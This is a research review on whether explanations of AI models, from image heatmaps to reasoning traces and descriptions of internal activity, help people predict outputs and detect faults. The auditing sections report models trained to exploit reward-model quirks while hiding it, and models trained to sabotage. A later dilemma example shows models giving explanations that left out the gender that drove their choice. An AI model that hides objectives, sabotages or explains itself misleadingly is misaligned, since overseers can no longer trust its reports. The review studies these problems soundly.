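There are good reasons to doubt the deletion score. Software can't remove a pixel from an image, so it has to replace it with something, such as black, grey, a blur or random noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement used. They call the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. Two of them, Fel and Cadène, had also worked on the study with Colin.

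A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose a model's score is 3 × (first pixel) + 1 × (second pixel), and the pixels have brightness 0.1 and 0.9. Turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 0.3, and turning the second black lowers it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. If we instead add random noise averaging 0.5 to each pixel in turn, the score changes by 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first seems more important. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that are weighted sums. When pixels are turned black, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. When noise is added, Saliency and SmoothGrad are the best. Five of the six methods Colin and colleagues tested are in one of these two groups, so a different replacement could have changed their faithfulness ranking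 without changing the human results.

The companion *insertion* test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings are steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score comes from images so damaged that they are unlike the model's normal inputs. According to a survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), different faithfulness tests usually rank heatmap methods differently. Developers still use these tests. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for optimising the insertion and deletion curves, but acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to settings.

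The control heatmaps give a rougher comparison that doesn't depend on any of these scores. They highlighted visually striking parts of each picture without taking the model into account, so they were about as unfaithful as a heatmap can be. In the husky task they scored 0.95, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM and between 1.06 and 1.22 for the rest. It seems to have mattered a good deal in that task whether a heatmap described the model at all, even though deletion scores didn't show which of the six methods that did describe it helped more. Colin and colleagues also take the 0.95 to mean that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That is less convincing, since 0.95 is close to 1 and the same kind of control scored 1.02 on leaves.

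### Predicting outputs and catching errors

Participants in these tasks had to predict the model's output, not say whether it was wrong. With huskies and wolves, predicting the output is close to spotting errors, because most people can recognise a wolf, and someone who also expects the model to answer "husky" has foreseen a mistake. The model was wrong on half of the images, so the Grad-CAM group, which predicted 84.1% of its outputs in the last session, must have foreseen at least 68% of its errors. With leaves, participants didn't know the plants, so they could learn to predict the model perfectly and still have no idea which answers were right.

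The setting also made faults easier to find. Participants knew that the model made mistakes, and their only task was to study how it behaved. People who use a model for ordinary work may not be looking for a shortcut.

### Why the heatmaps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues considered two further reasons for the failures. One was that some heatmaps might be too complicated to read. They measured complexity by the size of each heatmap's compressed file. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the others.

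They put more weight on the other reason, that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used but not what it responded to in them. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their shape, size or colour. This should matter most when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. Colin and colleagues cut out those parts and measured their similarity with software that approximates human judgement. Similarity was higher on the foxes (0.378 to 0.410 across methods) than on the huskies (0.241 to 0.309).

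The idea is plausible, but the leaf results don't fit it well. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on leaves, slightly above every value for the foxes, and it still helped people significantly. With only three tasks, any other difference between the fox task and the other two could also explain the failure. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, adds that the models may be part of the problem, because they might use features that people wouldn't recognise even in a perfect explanation.

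Some of the same researchers then built CRAFT, a method to supply the missing information (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). In one of their examples, a model labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows roughly which parts of the image influenced the model. CRAFT breaks the evidence into recurring visual concepts, each with example images. Here the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people shovelling snow. In the same kind of test that Colin and colleagues had used, CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions on two of three tasks. Fel and colleagues also report that it estimates the importance of concepts more faithfully than earlier methods did. Since both the faithfulness and the content of the explanations changed, we can't tell from this result which of them helped.

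*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran the test with 465 people. Its method accepts an image region as the evidence for one of the model's internal features only if blurring that region switches the feature off. People who studied these explanations predicted the model's output significantly better than people who studied explanations from CRAFT or an older concept method, both for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers. The advantage was not significant for the two foxes. This is some of the best evidence that checking an explanation against the model helps people, although the explanations again differed in appearance too.

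Researchers have run similar prediction tests on language models' explanations of their own answers, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations help predict the models' behaviour. Many of these tests use a language model in place of the human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that this model can ignore the explanation and rely on prior knowledge of the task.

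### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 participants photographs, each with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked them whether the label was right. Some photographs were of everyday ImageNet subjects, and others were of dogs, labelled by breed. About a third of the labels were correct, another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes the researchers had caused by altering the image almost invisibly.

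One group saw only this information. Another also saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and a third also saw heatmaps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the model most confident. A fourth group saw heatmaps from software that highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

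| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object highlighted | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, heatmaps that described the classifier did not help people significantly more than heatmaps that ignored it. On dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation, even though the method searches for the kind of pixels that faithfulness tests check for. People also did worse on dogs when shown the similar training images. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap tends to highlight a general area of the dog's body, which is little use to someone who can't tell the breeds apart. They also note that explanations tended to make people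 agree with wrong labels on altered dog photographs.

The heatmaps look better on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When the results are weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, people with heatmaps did roughly two to four percentage points better than people with only the confidence score. But the heatmaps made without using the classifier helped about as much, so the improvement probably didn't come from learning how the classifier had decided.

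Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with automatic scores for the heatmaps and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. Those scores measured whether a heatmap overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A faithful heatmap of the husky model would highlight the snow and score badly. The weak correlations therefore don't count against faithfulness scores. The comparison also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it didn't measure how well people catch errors.

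These results are fairly typical. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies in which people used such heatmaps and found that null effects were more common than benefits. In some studies, the heatmaps led people to agree with wrong predictions.

### Heatmaps from the wrong model

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, varied faithfulness much more crudely. They asked 1,058 people to guess someone's age from a photograph, with help from a fairly accurate model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but the heatmaps came from three sources. Some came from the model itself and mostly highlighted the eyes, wrinkles and mouth. Others came from a second model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on altered photographs so that it judged age by the brightness of the background. The rest were random and highlighted areas near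 the edge of the picture.

People's guesses were off by 10.0 years on average without any help and by 8.4 years with the prediction alone. When they also saw heatmaps, the error was 8.0 years with the model's own, 8.5 with the other model's and 8.7 with the random ones. None of the differences between heatmaps was significant. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each guess was to the model's prediction. Neither kind of faulty heatmap significantly lowered trust, even when the prediction was poor. On a seven-point scale for how clear and reasonable the explanations were, the random heatmaps still averaged 4.71, compared with 5.37 for the model's own.

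Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the model had done a poor job of finding the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was sensible, because the predictions came from a good model regardless of what the heatmap showed. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people treat a strange heatmap as a warning than of whether they are misled by one. Most participants apparently didn't treat it as a warning, which would be a problem if the model had been basing its predictions on the wall behind the person.

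The results also don't rule out a real effect. The averages all fall in the order we would expect if better heatmaps helped. The estimates are consistent with random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's prediction, which would be a substantial loss of trust.

### Faithfulness scores and bias in text

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between faithfulness scores and usefulness in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, though their main test had no human readers. They studied models that label online comments as toxic or not. They measured bias by swapping words that identify a group, such as "black" and "white", and recording how much the model's confidence changed. They then checked whether attribution methods gave those words higher scores in the comments where the swap had a larger effect. A method that did this well could flag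 biased predictions.

The researchers measured each method's faithfulness by how much the model's output changed when they masked the words the method ranked highest, and how much it changed when they kept only those words. They found no clear link between these scores and the method's ability to expose racial bias. For BERT, an older language model, the method with the best faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured bias. A much lower-scoring method, which reads off the model's attention weights, reached 0.62.

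"No clear link" is a fair description of the results, but they are not strong evidence that no link exists. Wang and colleagues list two faithfulness scores for each of fifteen methods on BERT and on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. In all four sets of scores, methods that scored higher on faithfulness tended to be better at exposing bias, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. With so few methods, many of them closely related, none of these correlations is distinguishable from chance.

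Wang and colleagues' measure of usefulness is also a kind of faithfulness test, since it compares the score a method gives a group word with the effect of changing that word. The general tests cover every word in the comment and mask words instead of swapping them, so a method can do well on those tests and badly on the few words that matter for bias. In the bail experiment, too, accuracy about a few features mattered far more than overall accuracy.

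Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which six annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The study had no comparison without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations helped. The correlation between the ratings and the measured bias ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, depending on the explanation method. The method that annotators found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12, although it was one of the better methods in the automatic test of exposing bias.

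## Finding a fault that nobody has warned the reader about

The six annotators who rated those explanations knew they were looking for racial bias. Often nobody knows what might be wrong with a model, and an explanation that helps people confirm a suspected fault may not help them notice an unexpected one.

Suppose a model grades arthritis from knee X-rays but has learned to rely on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. An engineer who suspects the tag can pick out tagged X-rays and check whether the heatmaps highlight it. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across a tagged X-ray, notice the tag among the other highlighted areas, and realise that it has no medical meaning. If one X-ray in 50 had a tag, someone who looked at 20 random heatmaps would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing at least one with a tag.

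The engineer who suspects the tag may not need an explanation, because pasting the tag onto other X-rays and checking whether the outputs change is a more direct test. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations help people find such faults in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the paper that the knee example comes from.

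### Models with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they altered the training images of only one class. For example, they might paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. The other two shortcuts were vertical stripes and a slight background blur that is hard to see.

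They then checked that each model had really learned the shortcut:

spurious score = share of images that switch to the altered class when the shortcut is added

The calculation uses only images that lack the shortcut and that the model had assigned to another class. If adding the tag makes the model reclassify 90 of 100 such X-rays as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any shortcut, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts in every class.

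They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The second was a concept method called TCAV, which measures how much the model's score for a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, for which someone has collected example images. The third was a ranking of training images by how much each influenced the model's output on a new image.

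All three depend on the user making the right choice beforehand. A heatmap can reveal the tag only on a tagged image, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts. TCAV can measure the tag's influence only if someone has made the tag one of the concepts. The ranking will bring up tagged training images if the user starts from a tagged image.

### Comparing explanations of faulty and sound models

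Before involving people, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps automatically with a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" heatmap in this table highlights only the shortcut. All the numbers are for SmoothGrad.

| Heatmaps compared | Hand X-rays, tag | Dogs, tag | Hand X-rays, blur |
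|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and the ideal, shortcut present | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Sound model and the ideal, shortcut present | 0.53 | 0.73 | – |
| Faulty and sound model, shortcut present | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Faulty and sound model, shortcut absent | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Heatmaps of the faulty models highlighted the tag. They mostly failed to highlight the blur, even though those models relied on it just as heavily. The problem in the blur case is the explanation, and reading it more carefully would not make up for that.

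Heatmaps of the sound models also resembled the ideal when the tag was present. On dogs, the similarity was 0.73 for sound models and 0.76 for faulty ones, so a highlighted tag would be poor evidence that a model relied on the tag. A reader who knew about the tag could wrongly conclude that a sound model was faulty.

The last row, which represents a user who sees only images without the shortcut, is harder to interpret. The similarity is weak by the paper's own scale, which means that the faulty and sound models' heatmaps did look different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that this user would get no warning. They may be right, because a real user has only one model to look at, and a faulty model's heatmap can differ from a sound model's without looking wrong.

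The concept method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues included them among the concepts, but it struggled with the blur even when they included it. When they left the shortcut out and compared only legitimate concepts, such as the joints a radiologist would inspect, they could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

### The study with 200 people

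Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some faulty and some sound. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some learned in advance that the model might rely on a shortcut and the rest did not. They saw the model's predictions alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings:

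| Shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty models. With a warning, only people shown concept explanations rejected the models, giving a median rating of 2. The researchers say even these explanations helped only when the shortcut was visible.

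The study's criterion was whether people reject a faulty model, but the ratings look different if we ask whether people could tell faulty models from sound ones. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concepts rated faulty models one point lower than sound ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. This is a small sign that the explanations helped people notice faults, and the study's main conclusion leaves it out. The warning did not widen the gap for people who saw concepts. It lowered their ratings of both kinds of model by a point, which looks more like general suspicion than better detection.

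These findings are not firm. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and Adebayo and colleagues mark some ratings as statistically significant without reporting the test results. People who received the warning but no explanation rated faulty models a point higher than sound ones, so a one-point difference may not mean much. The study varied the type of explanation and the warning, and it measured willingness to recommend a model, not whether anyone had identified the shortcut.

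### Information that people may not be able to see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to this work, argues that explanations often do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts. The study used a trained classifier in place of human participants. The classifier looked at one explanation at a time and decided whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is chance.

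For each shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. It correctly identified whether a heatmap came from a faulty or a sound model 99% to 100% of the time on one set of pictures, and 72% to 83% of the time on the other. It did better than chance even on pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class. In the easier set, its accuracy on such pictures was at least 98%, although the researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person to the fault.

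The result shows that an explanation can contain evidence of a fault in a form that people don't notice, like the film reviews in which the positions of the highlights gave away the verdict. It is weaker evidence about unknown shortcuts than the title suggests, because the classifier had been trained on explanations of 140 models, with labels for the same shortcut it was tested on. A person with the same training would have had extensive warning about that fault.

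Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simple test, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for resemblance to the ideal, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the similarity table above, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 people.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Dog breeds are a low-stakes subject, and only about half of those participants had any experience training models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states judged cases in their own profession.

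According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, each clinician received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including lab results and a chest X-ray, and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw heatmaps meant to show which parts of the X-ray the model used.

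*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant such heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the problem and disregard the predictions.

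Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. Heatmaps came with a similar gain, 1.5 points, when the model was accurate, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians with bad predictions in particular.

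The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in *specificity*, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. A University of Michigan page with the same title shows a case in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

One objection is that the clinicians may not have understood the heatmaps. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating". Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. Someone who doesn't know this would have little reason to read a highlighted shoulder as a sign of bias. A clinician would also have to work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age. The researchers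 suggest that training, or explanations in words, might work better.

This objection limits what the study shows about explanations in general. It is a weak defence of heatmaps as a safeguard in hospitals, because the clinicians who would use them there are presumably no better informed than the participants. However, the study was a web survey and its participants were younger than the average clinician, so behaviour on a ward could differ. The study also varied only whether clinicians saw heatmaps, not how faithful the heatmaps were.

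Other medical studies had similar results. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Of the decisions the surgeons changed after seeing a heatmap, 31% changed for the worse. In another study in the review, 97 participants from several medical specialties rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust.

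### Skilled teams with time and several tools

All of these people saw one kind of explanation, and nobody expected them to investigate. Marks and colleagues gave experts a much better chance in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They ran an *auditing game*, in which one group plants a fault in a model and other groups try to find it. Three of the four teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

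Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of this game in which the model puts chocolate into every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions, and the auditor must find the one motive behind these habits. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on invented research documents about 52 odd preferences of reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of those preferences and hide that it was doing so.

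The teams' success shows that skilled people can find a fault without being told what it is, but it can't be credited to faithful explanations alone. The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show how much each one helped. Anthropic says the interpretability tools in earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data, which contained documents that described the fault outright.

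Later work with AI auditors supports this reading. A *sparse autoencoder*, a common tool, breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier finding that AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. They suggest the tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

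A game with four teams is also a very small experiment. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. The teams also knew that there was something to find. The only model they examined was faulty, so the game couldn't measure how often they would report a fault in a model that had none.

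### Describing internal activity in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that produces, in words, the kind of explanation Jabbour's team asked for. One copy of a language model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a short description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, and the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them by other means.

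In their version of the auditing game, AI auditors with no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them. The descriptions helped auditors connect the odd habits to a single cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Auditors who could search the training data did better with only its first part, which contained the invented documents, than with all of it. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to originate, and this apparently hurt their results even though the evidence was available to them.

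*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when AI auditors examined 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the auditors, who used them too little, failed to separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Auditors who could only chat with the model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time, and sparse autoencoders added little. With the best tool, auditors succeeded 58.0% of the time. That tool used another language model to write many varied prompts and showed the auditor the faulty model's responses, without explaining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

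There is less evidence from people. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of internal activity reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, but a language model reads the descriptions, not a person. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) had people try simplified analyses of a model's internals but collected only their subjective ratings. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives some idea of the effort involved. Its participants took 25 minutes on average to work out from example images what two features inside an image model responded to (bare branches and bodies of water).

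The best example of people using such descriptions is an informal one from Anthropic. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Researchers read descriptions of its internal activity and saw that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before the message contained any plausible clue. They guessed that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies, and they later found such data. The fault arose naturally and nobody had suspected its cause, but the researchers already knew from the strange replies that something was wrong. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how long they would have taken to find the cause without the descriptions.

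Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was an easier test than the auditing game. Because the person and the AI worked together, the result doesn't show what the person would have caught alone.

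## Can people tell from written reasoning how the model decided?

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its internal activity or search its training data, so to learn how it reached an answer they have to read its reasoning trace or ask it to explain itself. A step in the trace may have depended on something other than the step that seems to lead to it, even though the trace is ordinary prose and looks easy to follow. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell what a step depended on.

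### Which earlier sentence made the difference

Levy and colleagues used 30 traces in which two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school maths problems. To find out which sentences affected which later ones, they followed these steps:

1. Choose a sentence in the trace as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
3. Let the model write the next sentence again from the shortened text.
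4. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is to the target in meaning, on a ten-point scale.

The researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target if the rating was 2 or less and as not a cause if it was 8 or more, and they left out the cases in between. They set the models to always pick the most likely next word, so that any change had to come from the deletion. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again.

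Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then each answered 50 questions. Every question showed the maths problem, the trace up to the target, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause. As a hint, it also showed how the new sentence began after the deletion. High scorers earned a bonus.

On average, people chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer didn't help. Neither did a background in science or engineering, frequent use of AI, or familiarity with reasoning traces, although only 12 of the 80 people were unfamiliar with the traces.

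On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the people picked the same sentence, which would almost never happen if everyone guessed. The most popular answer was right on 40% of these questions, according to the body of the paper. The abstract gives 42%, which doesn't fit 25 questions, since 10 right answers would be 40% and 11 would be 44%. People averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so people's intuitions about those traces led them away from the right answer.

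Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning traces at face value. The strength of this conclusion depends on whether the deletion test identifies what a model relied on.

### What the deletion test picks up

In one of the questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model must work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

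- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B looks sensible because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

Deleting B made no difference, but this doesn't prove that the model had ignored B. The problem, which stayed in the prompt, also gives the length of each sprint. The model could have taken the figure from B the first time and from the problem once B was gone. A deletion test misses any cause that another source can replace in this way, and traces for maths problems often repeat the problem's figures.

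Deleting C changed the next sentence, but it may not have changed the reasoning. The calculation is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 whether that sentence repeats the sprint length or announces a plan. The test covers only the target sentence, not the working or the answer that follows.

A question about a dance class shows more clearly how the test can pick up changes in wording. The model has to calculate 25% of 16, and the target sentence is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the new sentence began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". This is the same calculation done another way, but the deletion counted as a cause, so the similarity rating must have been 2 or less. Levy and colleagues checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them, so they apparently count such differences as changes in meaning.

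Another difficulty arises when the model always picks the most likely word. If two continuations are almost equally likely, deleting nearly any sentence could change which one it writes. Sampling many continuations with and without the sentence would show how much it mattered.

Some questions are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. In one, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most people instead chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the trace repeated this just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. A careful reader might have noticed the repetition.

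In another example, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The most popular answer was an earlier sentence calculating the discounted price, but the sentence that mattered was "Okay, let's see." at the start. Without it, the model went straight on to state the total. A reader would probably take the "Wait" as a sign that the model had noticed a possible problem, when it may have been little more than a habit of phrasing.

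The results are good evidence that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how a model reached its answer. They are also little evidence of whether people can catch errors, because the models had solved every problem correctly. To catch a flaw in the decision, such as copying a hint, a reader would need to know what the answer depended on, which this test didn't measure.

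### Predicting answers to altered questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested simulatability, the ability to predict a model's answers to altered questions. It used 18 language models from 2025 and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. In one type of case, a model reads a short profile of an employee, says whether the person is likely to leave soon, and explains why. A predictor then sees a similar profile, usually with one or two details changed, and guesses the model's answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

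The researchers measure the benefit with the *normalized simulatability gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that the explanations deliver. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, or 34.7%. A score of 1 would mean that predictors were always right with the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made them less accurate.

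All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of these models, and its last column gives the share of explanations that the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
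| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

About 7% of cases were highly misleading for frontier models, and up to 15% for the smallest ones. "Misleading" may be too strong for some of these cases, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation. Some may just have been hard to predict.

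Others clearly fit the label. In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Neither model's first explanation mentioned gender.

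This example comes from a set of moral dilemmas, where explanations helped least. The average score there was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a set about diabetes, and for several models the explanations made prediction worse. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, the two models tried scored 9.4% and 2.9%. So an overseer looking for hidden bias would probably get less help from explanations than the overall averages suggest.

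### How much of the gain comes from faithfulness

The paper treats the gain as a measure of faithfulness, but any sensible argument for the answer might also help a reader. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other four families, it fell by about two or three points.

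The models' own explanations were consistently better, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of how they decide. One pair of employee cases shows how this can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the same woman would leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited low pay in a junior job for someone of her age and education. When the profile was changed to give her more time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's new answer when they had that model's own explanation, and guessed wrong when they had the other model's.

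Still, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from another model, so most of the benefit evidently didn't require an explanation from the model that made the decision. The other model may often have decided on similar grounds, so its explanations could be fairly accurate for both.

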